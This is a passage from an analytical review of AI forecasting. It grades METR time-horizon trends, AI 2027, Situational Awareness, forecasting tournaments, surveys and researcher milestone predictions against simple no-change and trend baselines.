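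METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimates the trend with a larger set of tasks and gives three doubling times, depending on the first year included. The last column extends each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours).

| Years used | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 19 hours |
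| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 93 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, and all three are defensible. A long series averages out the noise in single measurements, but a short one is better if companies have changed how they build models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about ten times a year, up from three times a year before 2024, and its author expects growth to slow again.

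Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose among these lines in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a bit less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that its tasks can't reliably measure above 16 hours. The three lines in the table diverge in that range, so the measurements can't show which was right. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

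Estimates of past progress can also change. When METR changed its tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The shape of the curve matters too. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's earlier data. Such a curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at twice its height at the turning point, which they placed on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favors the S-curve because they fitted it to minimize errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons so that early models with horizons of seconds or minutes count as much as recent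 ones.

On METR's old scale, the best models had horizons of 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August, so a turning point between those dates implies that the curve from Ge and colleagues levels off at roughly three to five hours. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart eleven days after the date on the preprint. Its corrected estimate for the model in March was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of the plausible range, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues had offered the curve as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they thought continued exponential growth was plausible, so the result counts against the curve more than against them.

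The choice of which quantity to extrapolate can matter more than all of this. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. That difference is 4.3 doublings, or about a year of progress on the fastest trend in the table and more than two years on the slowest.

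### Trend lines for other technologies

Other technologies have much longer records than AI, so researchers can test the trend rule on them. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used cost data for 66 technologies. They put themselves in the position of a forecaster at many past dates, extended the trend from each, and compared the results with what happened. Costs tended to fall exponentially, with random shocks along the way, and a single formula described how errors grew with distance. In its simplest form, the average squared error is proportional to

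τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data behind the trend. The τ covers shocks that haven't happened yet, and the τ²/m covers the chance that the forecaster has misjudged the trend itself.

With ten years of data, the formula gives 1.1 for one year ahead, 20 for ten years and 120 for thirty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these numbers, so it is about four times as large at ten years as at one, and ten times as large at thirty. If a one-year forecast is typically off by 20%, the errors compound to a factor of 2.2 at ten years and nearly 7 at thirty. But for a technology whose cost halves every two years, a factor of 7 is only five or six years of progress. A fast trend can therefore give quite good dates even when its forecast of the level is poor.

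Meng and colleagues (2021) compared how well energy specialists and simple trend models forecast what several technologies, including solar panels and wind power, would cost in 2019. The models used only data available earlier, and they did better. The experts also gave narrower ranges, so the true cost fell outside them more often. But both groups underestimated how far costs would fall for almost every technology. The trend rule is therefore a hard baseline for experts to beat, though it can still be too cautious when governments and companies start pushing a technology harder.

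### Dates drawn from computing power

The best-known optimists of the 1980s and 1990s extended a trend in computing power until it matched their estimate of the human brain's capacity. Hans Moravec did this in *Mind Children* (1988), David Waltz made a similar argument the same year, and Ray Kurzweil followed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Such a forecast combines a claim about when a certain amount of computing power will be available at a certain price, which graders can check, with a claim that this amount is enough for human-level AI.

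Moravec estimated the brain's power at about 10 trillion calculations a second by scaling up from the retina. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 quadrillion, or 2,000 times Moravec's estimate. The results for the hardware claims below count the standard arithmetic operations that chip makers report.

| Claim | Outcome | Grade |
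|---|---|---|
| Moravec: brain power for $10 million by 2010 | A university cluster costing about $5 million passed 10 trillion in 2003 | Right, seven years early |
| Moravec: brain power for $1,000 by 2030 | A $700 graphics card passed 10 trillion in 2017 | Right, thirteen years early |
| Kurzweil: a supercomputer at 20 quadrillion by about 2010 | Supercomputers came close in 2012 | Two or three years late |
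| Kurzweil: the same for $1,000 by 2019 | A card at about that price was more than 1,000 times short | Wrong by decades at recent rates |

Moravec was too cautious because computing improved unusually fast in the 1990s. At the end of that decade, Kurzweil predicted that the growth rate would keep rising, but the speed-up proved temporary. A plain exponential would have been more accurate, so his forecasts for cheap hardware have negative skill relative to the trend rule.

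Hardware can reach a predicted threshold on time without showing that the threshold is enough for human-level AI. By 2012 the fastest supercomputers had more than 1,000 times the power that Moravec thought a brain needed, and none had human-level AI, so his threshold wasn't sufficient with the software of the time. If he was estimating a minimum, as his defenders can say, his threshold gives only the earliest possible date. The difference between his estimate and Kurzweil's matters just as much. They differ by a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings, which take 22 years if computing power doubles every two years.

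Kurzweil expected cheap hardware in 2019 and a machine that could pass for a person about ten years later, in 2029. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will deserve credit for the date. His argument will still have failed at the step about $1,000 computers, and companies will have built the AI by spending billions of dollars on a single system.

Recent forecasters have had to guess at thresholds too. The *AI 2027* team forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

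By August the team preferred another quantity, called *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the threshold at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32 adds only about four months, so this method is much less sensitive to the threshold. It is more sensitive to the current uplift. METR had measured uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, though it thought those figures too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by nearly a year.

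### AI 2027 and its pace

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes quantities and dates, so it is unusually easy to grade. The team says that trend extrapolations informed it.

The title misleads people about what the team believed. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder was 2030. The most likely year can come before the median, so a grader who records "2027" as the team's central forecast is scoring a claim they didn't make.

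In February 2026 the team reported that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The idea behind the figure, in its simplest form, is

Pace = time the scenario took to reach today's actual level ÷ time that has actually passed

For example, the scenario's leading company had a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Counting from April, this took two to three months in the scenario, depending on whether June means the first or the last day of the month, and six months in reality, so the actual pace was between a third and a half of the scenario's. Such estimates vary a lot when the periods are short. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that the predictions for August 2025 had more or less come true by the end of September, and judged the scenario substantially vindicated. Five months of the scenario took six months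 in reality, a pace of about 83%, so "a month behind" and "17% too slow" describe the same result.

The overall figure depends on how graders average. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives 58% to 66% when it averages over categories such as revenue and benchmarks. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team sensibly preferred the category average, even though it lowered their own score, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and they did not want one subject to dominate.

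The time-horizon data show that the measured pace of progress depends heavily on which prediction graders use as the baseline. The team used the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. Progress had run at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, because an error had made the graph's curve too steep. Ten months after publication, the horizon had reached the level that the model's trajectory predicted for month 10.4 and the published graph predicted for month 6.6.

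The team reported both figures, which use the same measurements, so the choice between them depends on what the grader counts as the forecast. Readers in April 2025 could see only the graph, and a prediction record should contain what people could read at the time, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the team's reasoning was sound.

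The team's largest error in predicting AI ability was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems that people have checked. The best score was 72% when they wrote, and they predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best result was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13.

### A plain trend from April 2025

The pace figures show how far reality fell behind the scenario, but not whether a simple rule would have been more accurate. We can calculate that for a few quantities.

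A trend forecast for SWE-bench Verified already existed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) had tested six ways of extending trends on older models. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release dates with a straight line gave an average error of about 12.5 points. Predicting a general measure of ability first, and then the score from that, cut the error to between 8 and 10 points. The paper used one of these two-step methods to forecast a best score of 87% for January 2026. An S-shaped curve from 72% in April 2025 to 87% in January 2026 passes through about 78% at the end of June 2025.

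OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later gave its annualised revenue as $2 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2024. Another tripling would have brought it to $18 billion in 2025. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion at the end of March 2025. At that rate of growth, its valuation would have reached $500 billion by late August.

| Quantity | What happened | AI 2027 | Plain trend | No change |
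|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 74.5% | 85% | about 78% | 72% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | about $20 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion | about $6 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | October 2025 | June 2025 | late August 2025 | never |

The plain trend beat the scenario on two quantities and tied on the third. On the benchmark, the scenario was wrong by 10.5 points and the trend by about 3.5, so the scenario's skill score against the trend is 1 − 10.5/3.5 = −2. A forecast of no change did better than either over those three months. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, and the forecast of 87% was closer than April's score of 72%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative, but it was too optimistic.

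Time horizons allow a similar test. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the best horizon on METR's original scale grew from 56 minutes to 289 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. METR's headline figure in March 2025 was one doubling every seven months. At that rate, the growth would have taken nearly 17 months, so actual growth was 1.8 times as fast as the long-term trend. METR's data also showed faster growth since 2024, with horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, the growth would have taken 9.5 months, so actual growth was 1.05 times as fast as the recent trend.

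The faster of the two trends was about as accurate as the better of the two *AI 2027* trajectories, although the comparison is loose because the team used the 80% horizon and slightly different dates. The scenario was much more accurate than the slower trend. Someone in April 2025 could have defended either trend.

### Where the scenario and the trend part

The team's predictions for 2025 showed little skill beyond the trend rule. This doesn't count much against the team, because the story mostly continued existing trends up to that point. Its distinctive claim is that AI will speed up AI research, so that progress outpaces the existing trend from 2026. The trend rule doesn't predict this, so the later chapters can show whether the team has skill beyond it.

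In August 2026 the team raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the rise came about because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. That makes sense for measuring current speed, but it also removed the SWE-bench miss, which belongs in any record of how well the team predicts. Their biggest error was on a survey measure of public attention to AI, which hadn't risen as the scenario predicted. They later wondered whether they should have left it out, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. They thought the scenario's chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, but counted the next one, in which China centralises its AI projects, as more of a miss.

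In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, and calculated that the scenario doesn't reach that level until five months later.

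On this measure, 24 months of the scenario's story took 19 months in reality, a pace of about 1.26. A plain trend implies no speed-up. Both forecasts were too slow, but the scenario was closer, and this is the first point on which it clearly beats the trend rule.

The evidence has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The low end of METR's range for the speed-up from AI is only about 1.2. Nine months earlier, the team had judged research speed to be one of the areas where reality was behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its early 2025 level.

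Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's trend overstate how long a task models can handle in real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on the length of task their models can handle in the companies' own work. At 80% reliability, extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives horizons more than 110 times as long as either figure. Redwood Research found a gap of only two or three times between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, and saw little sign of it growing quickly. These results are hard to reconcile because Naam compares companies' figures with extrapolated horizons, while Redwood estimates a gap between two kinds of task. If Naam is right, someone who extends METR's line to "year-long tasks"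 has forecast a benchmark result and still needs a separate argument about real work.

The team's other forecasts have moved a lot since April 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Even his August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. So if METR's estimate is right, the 2025 story was more accurate on this point than the model the same people built with another year of data. As with I. J. Good's four dates, a grader should decide in advance whether to score the first forecast, the last or all of them.

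### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case a year earlier in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which argues that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The grader built a website around the scorecard and had a lot of help from Claude with the research, but published in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

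The scorecard has no baseline, and adding one changes how impressive its verdicts look. Aschenbrenner expected computing power and better algorithms each to add half an order of magnitude a year (about 3.2 times each, or 10 times together). An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle found this pace roughly right. But Aschenbrenner took those rates from past growth, so the trend rule would have scored just as well. The trend rule would not have predicted, as he did, that investment would accelerate towards a trillion dollars. This prediction is his best evidence of skill, because investment grew even faster than he projected.

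His clear miss was predicting that freely available models would fall behind while the leading companies guarded their secrets. The scorecard put the best of these models about three to six months behind in mid-2026. The no-change rule would have been more accurate, since it implied that they would stay close to the leaders. A reader objected that the gap still gives the leading companies an advantage, and the grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge. The verdict will change back to open if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

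One of the scorecard's grades is already out of date. The scorecard judged revenue to be well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, and put Anthropic's at $19 to $20 billion in the spring. Fortune (November 2026), in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Whether the sketch now looks right depends on whether Aschenbrenner meant one company or several.

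The prediction about AI researchers had 18 months left when the grader marked it open. It is the only one that neither extending the trend in computing power nor assuming no change could have produced without a guess about the threshold. Lifland and colleagues now expect much the same thing in the same year, so one outcome will settle the boldest claim in both records.

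## Experts, superforecasters and crowds against simple rules

Anyone grading Brooks, Marcus or the *AI 2027* team has to build a baseline after the fact. Organised forecasting exercises avoid much of that work because many people answer the same questions at about the same time, with the same definitions and deadlines. Each group can serve as a baseline for another, and a grader can also score the no-change and trend rules on the same questions. These rules measure something different from the comparisons between groups. Comparing experts with superforecasters shows which group did better, but not whether either did well, because the better of two poor forecasters still has a positive skill score against the other.

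### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that persuaded other participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The organisers' report for the Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred.

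| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score on QuALITY, a benchmark of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

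The experts forecast these outcomes better than the superforecasters did, giving them about two and a half times as much probability, but on the olympiad question both groups did only a little better than the no-change rule. If we score that question as a plain yes or no, the experts' Brier score is 0.84, the superforecasters' is 0.95 and the no-change rule's is 1. The experts' skill score against the superforecasters is therefore 0.12.

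All four outcomes followed from language models improving faster than most people expected, so they amount to roughly one surprise, which may extend beyond benchmarks. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tournament's forecasts of growth in training spending and algorithmic progress were mostly well below Epoch AI's estimates.

Professional forecasters had underestimated one of these benchmarks before. In a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021, they predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model reached about 50%. The forecasters were too low again in Steinhardt's next contest, on scores for 2023. His own forecasts were much closer, and the MATH and MMLU results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles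 of the ranges he had given. Experts underestimated progress in these contests by even more than the forecasters did, which reverses the order in the tournament. So a grader shouldn't assume that the tournament's ranking on AI holds for experts and forecasters in general.

### Why the two groups tied

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

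The climate questions help explain the tie. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups overestimated progress on these questions, the experts by more.

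The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields. This helped them on AI, where change came quickly, and hurt them on climate technology, where it was slow. A tournament with twenty AI questions and two on climate would probably have made the experts look like the better forecasters overall, and the opposite mix would have favoured the superforecasters. A grader who reads only the overall result would miss this effect of the question mix.

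Both groups found simple rules harder to beat than the public's forecasts. Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile. But individuals did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that moved slowly.

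This result may not hold for AI. The institute's summary doesn't report results for the AI questions separately, and it doesn't specify which years or what shape of curve the trend rule used. The no-change rule would have kept the benchmark scores at their 2022 levels and predicted no gold-medal machine in 2025. It would have missed all four outcomes in the table, so anyone who gave them some probability probably did better. The trend rule is harder to judge because young benchmarks have few earlier scores. A line through two or three of them could have been far too low or far too high, depending on which scores the organisers chose.

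The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It was no better than the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it was slightly better than the no-change rule. Taking the median helps when people make errors in different directions. Suppose three forecasters predict scores of 40, 55 and 85. If the true score is 60, they are wrong by 17 points on average, but their median is wrong by only 5. If the true score is 90, they are wrong by 30 on average and their median by 35. The median reduces errors that differ between people but keeps those that most people share, such as a general belief that AI will slow down.

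The tournament could not show whose long-range warnings to trust, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have a better Brier score than the superforecasters, 0.83 against 0.98, but both will have done worse than a forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25.

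### A survey that beat the no-change rule

People with fewer credentials did much better against the no-change rule in a survey about 2025. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict about eight measures of AI for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were an unusual group, according to Epoch AI. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

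The table uses the starting values, median forecasts and outcomes that Epoch AI published. The last column, calculated for this reference, is the median forecast's error divided by the error of predicting no change. A ratio below 1 means the median forecast was more accurate. The skill score is 1 minus this ratio.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
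| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.04 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.26 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.43 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.77 |
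| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 7.9 |

The median forecast beat the no-change rule on six of the seven measures. The overall result depends on how a grader combines the ratios of the forecast's error to the rule's error. The median ratio is 0.43, which suggests considerable skill, but the mean is 1.4, which is worse than no change. The question about public concern accounts for the difference. The true change was so small that the rule was off by less than 0.2 points, so the forecast's error of 1.4 points produced a very large ratio. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a round number. Counting wins or taking the median is safer than averaging such ratios.

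The survey's success doesn't show that its respondents were better forecasters than the tournament's, because the two groups never answered the same questions. AI Digest picked mostly benchmarks that were rising fast, where the no-change rule does worst. The tournament included many rare events and slow-moving quantities, where the rule is hard to beat.

### Where the count starts

The no-change rule needs a present value, and people could reasonably disagree about that value for several of these measures. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55% when the survey opened and 62% later in December. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had reached 71.7%. Late respondents saw that figure, but according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), it doesn't count under the survey's rules because OpenAI had let the model try each problem five times and kept the best attempt.

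| Starting score on SWE-bench Verified | Error of no change | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (before December) | 25.9 points | 0.27 |
| 62% (best score under the rules) | 18.9 points | 0.38 |
| 71.7% (o3, best of five attempts) | 9.2 points | 0.77 |

The same forecast of 88% looks skilful in the first row and only modestly useful in the last. The scenario *AI 2027* also overshot on this benchmark, as the AI Futures Project noted when it graded its own predictions. A published trend forecast of 87% for January 2026 overshot by about 6 points and the survey median was off by 7, so the crowd did no better than the trend.

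For Cybench, AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for another model. Starting the baseline from 45% raises the ratio from 0.43 to 0.54. The 35% figure is the fairer starting point for judging these respondents, because a baseline shouldn't use information they lacked, but someone who had found the higher figure would deserve credit for the search.

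The best ratio in the table was partly luck. The combined median forecast on the FrontierMath question was 40%, almost exactly the outcome, because it fell between two groups that had both missed. Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10 points too high. The best score was 2% when the first group answered and 24% when the second did, so their ratios are about 0.78 and 0.6.

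On revenue, the median forecast of $16 billion comfortably beat the no-change rule but did worse than the trend rule. In the survey's notes, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a factor of 2.25 in eight months. Two more such rises would have brought it to $18.2 billion by December 2025. Extending Anthropic's growth, from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, gives about $6.3 billion. With xAI left at $0.1 billion, the trend rule gives a total of $24.6 billion. That total missed by $5.8 billion and the median forecast missed by $14.4 billion, so the forecasters' skill score against this trend is about −1.5.

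Respondents could have built the same trend from the notes they had, or a very different one. OpenAI's revenue rose only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, and extending that trend gives less than $6 billion. Epoch AI read some respondents' reasons and found that many assumed revenue would double or triple each year. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times, measured from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

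### Grading without a rival

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk rating for its models in each of four areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI then changed its rating system and dropped persuasion, so nobody could grade that question.

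Sources disagree on whether the weapons question can be graded. AI Digest wrote in mid-2025 that it would have to leave it unresolved because OpenAI now tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI later marked it "Yes", judging that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the old standard. The events in two of the other questions had already happened. If the weapons question counts, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%. Without it, they score 0.14. The forecasts easily beat the no-change rule, which scores 1 either way, but whether they beat always saying 50% depends on whether the weapons question is counted.

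Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. These ranges can be judged without comparing them to other forecasters or a simple rule, because about 80% of them should contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% did, which is quite good. On revenue, only 58% did, so respondents were overconfident as well as too low. However, anyone can pass this check by giving very wide ranges. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges at all, and they may have been the more careful ones.

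Beliefs about the far future made little difference to accuracy here either. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, but the gap could easily have been due to chance.

### Metaculus and the meaning of chance

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress, with prize money, on the forecasting website Metaculus, and 69 had been settled by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, graded the site's combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with better records. Most of these questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

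Prieto found no bias when he pooled all the questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled, much as they did in the persuasion tournament. The forecasts for benchmarks were too low, while those for computing power and the number of research papers were too high. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures had much to do with AI. The computing questions relied on a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on when conferences have their deadlines.

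His baseline was chance, meaning a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range of possible answers. About 70% of the forecasts beat it. On the score he used, this baseline gets zero and higher is better. The average for these questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. A group of strong Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists had averaged 1.77 on eleven earlier AI questions.

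Chance, meaning an even spread of probability over every allowed answer, can be very easy to beat. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60% and a question about the future record allows any answer from 0% to 100%. A record can't fall, so a forecaster who knows nothing else can spread the probability evenly over 60% to 100% and give the true answer 2.5 times the probability that chance does. A narrow win over chance is therefore weak evidence of insight into AI, though how easy the win is depends on the range the question writer chose.

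Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes Vasco Grilo's comparison of Metaculus with Laplace's rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, including 56 about AI. Metaculus's score beat the rule's by 1.25 on all questions and by 0.88, about 30% less, on the AI ones. The smaller margin may mean that AI is harder to predict, but Alexander points out that Metaculus may have asked harder questions about AI. We can't tell which from these margins, because they come from different sets of questions.

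### Researchers and their 32 milestones

The longest list of dated predictions comes from surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 Katja Grace asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. About a fifth, 352 people, replied. She repeated the questions in summer 2022, and about 740 people replied, most of them new. Alexander compared the median dates with events up to 2023, and this table adds one later outcome.

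| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

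Alexander's first verdict on the 2016 group was "just right". He counted six milestones that came sooner than the median date and six that came later or were overdue, so the forecasts were not skewed toward dates that were too early or too late. Only one miss, Angry Birds, fell outside the range that the researchers had considered 90% likely.

Forecasters can be right on average without knowing which milestones will come first. To test whether the researchers knew this, we again did our own calculation from Alexander's list, this time checking what each median date implied about the end of 2022. Nine of the 32 milestones had median dates of 2022 or earlier, so the researchers thought those more likely than not to have happened by then. Four of the nine had happened, as had six of the other 23. The researchers were therefore right on 4 + 17 = 21 milestones and wrong on 11. The no-change rule,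 which predicts that none of the milestones would have happened, was right on 22 and wrong on 10.

Like Sergeant Finley with his tornado forecasts, the researchers did worse than a rule that never predicts an event, but they identified some of the events and the rule identified none. Nine guesses placed at random among the 32 milestones would have caught about three of the ten that happened, and the researchers caught four. That is very little skill, even though their errors were impressively balanced. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about whether AI had reached two of the milestones, but if those two count as not reached, the rule still gets one more milestone right than the researchers.

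The 2022 group did worse. Nine milestones came before its median dates and none came after, and the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. Respondents may have assumed that anything on a list of future achievements hadn't happened yet, in which case the questionnaire would have caused some of the error. ChatGPT is a cleaner test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. It met five more milestones, which the researchers had put between four and ten years away.

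Alexander suspects that many respondents gave stock waiting times instead of predicting dates. Whenever they were asked, they would say a few years for a task that sounded easy, five to ten for a medium one and about fifty for a hard one. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It wouldn't have moved if respondents had kept the same expectations and there had been no news, and it would have moved six years if they had kept the same waiting times. If he is right, the 2016 group was lucky that its usual waiting times matched the actual pace of progress, and the 2022 group gave similar answers after the pace had changed.

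The mathematics milestone had not been reached when Alexander wrote, so his verdict couldn't include it. The 2016 group's date of 2066 turned out to be 40 years too late. The 2022 group's date of 2037 was much closer, but still 11 years too late.

### How the wording moves the answer

The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. The median date was 2061 for "high-level machine intelligence", when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The two definitions mean nearly the same thing, yet the answers are 77 years apart. A grader who holds the researchers to 2061 will therefore judge them differently from one who uses 2138.

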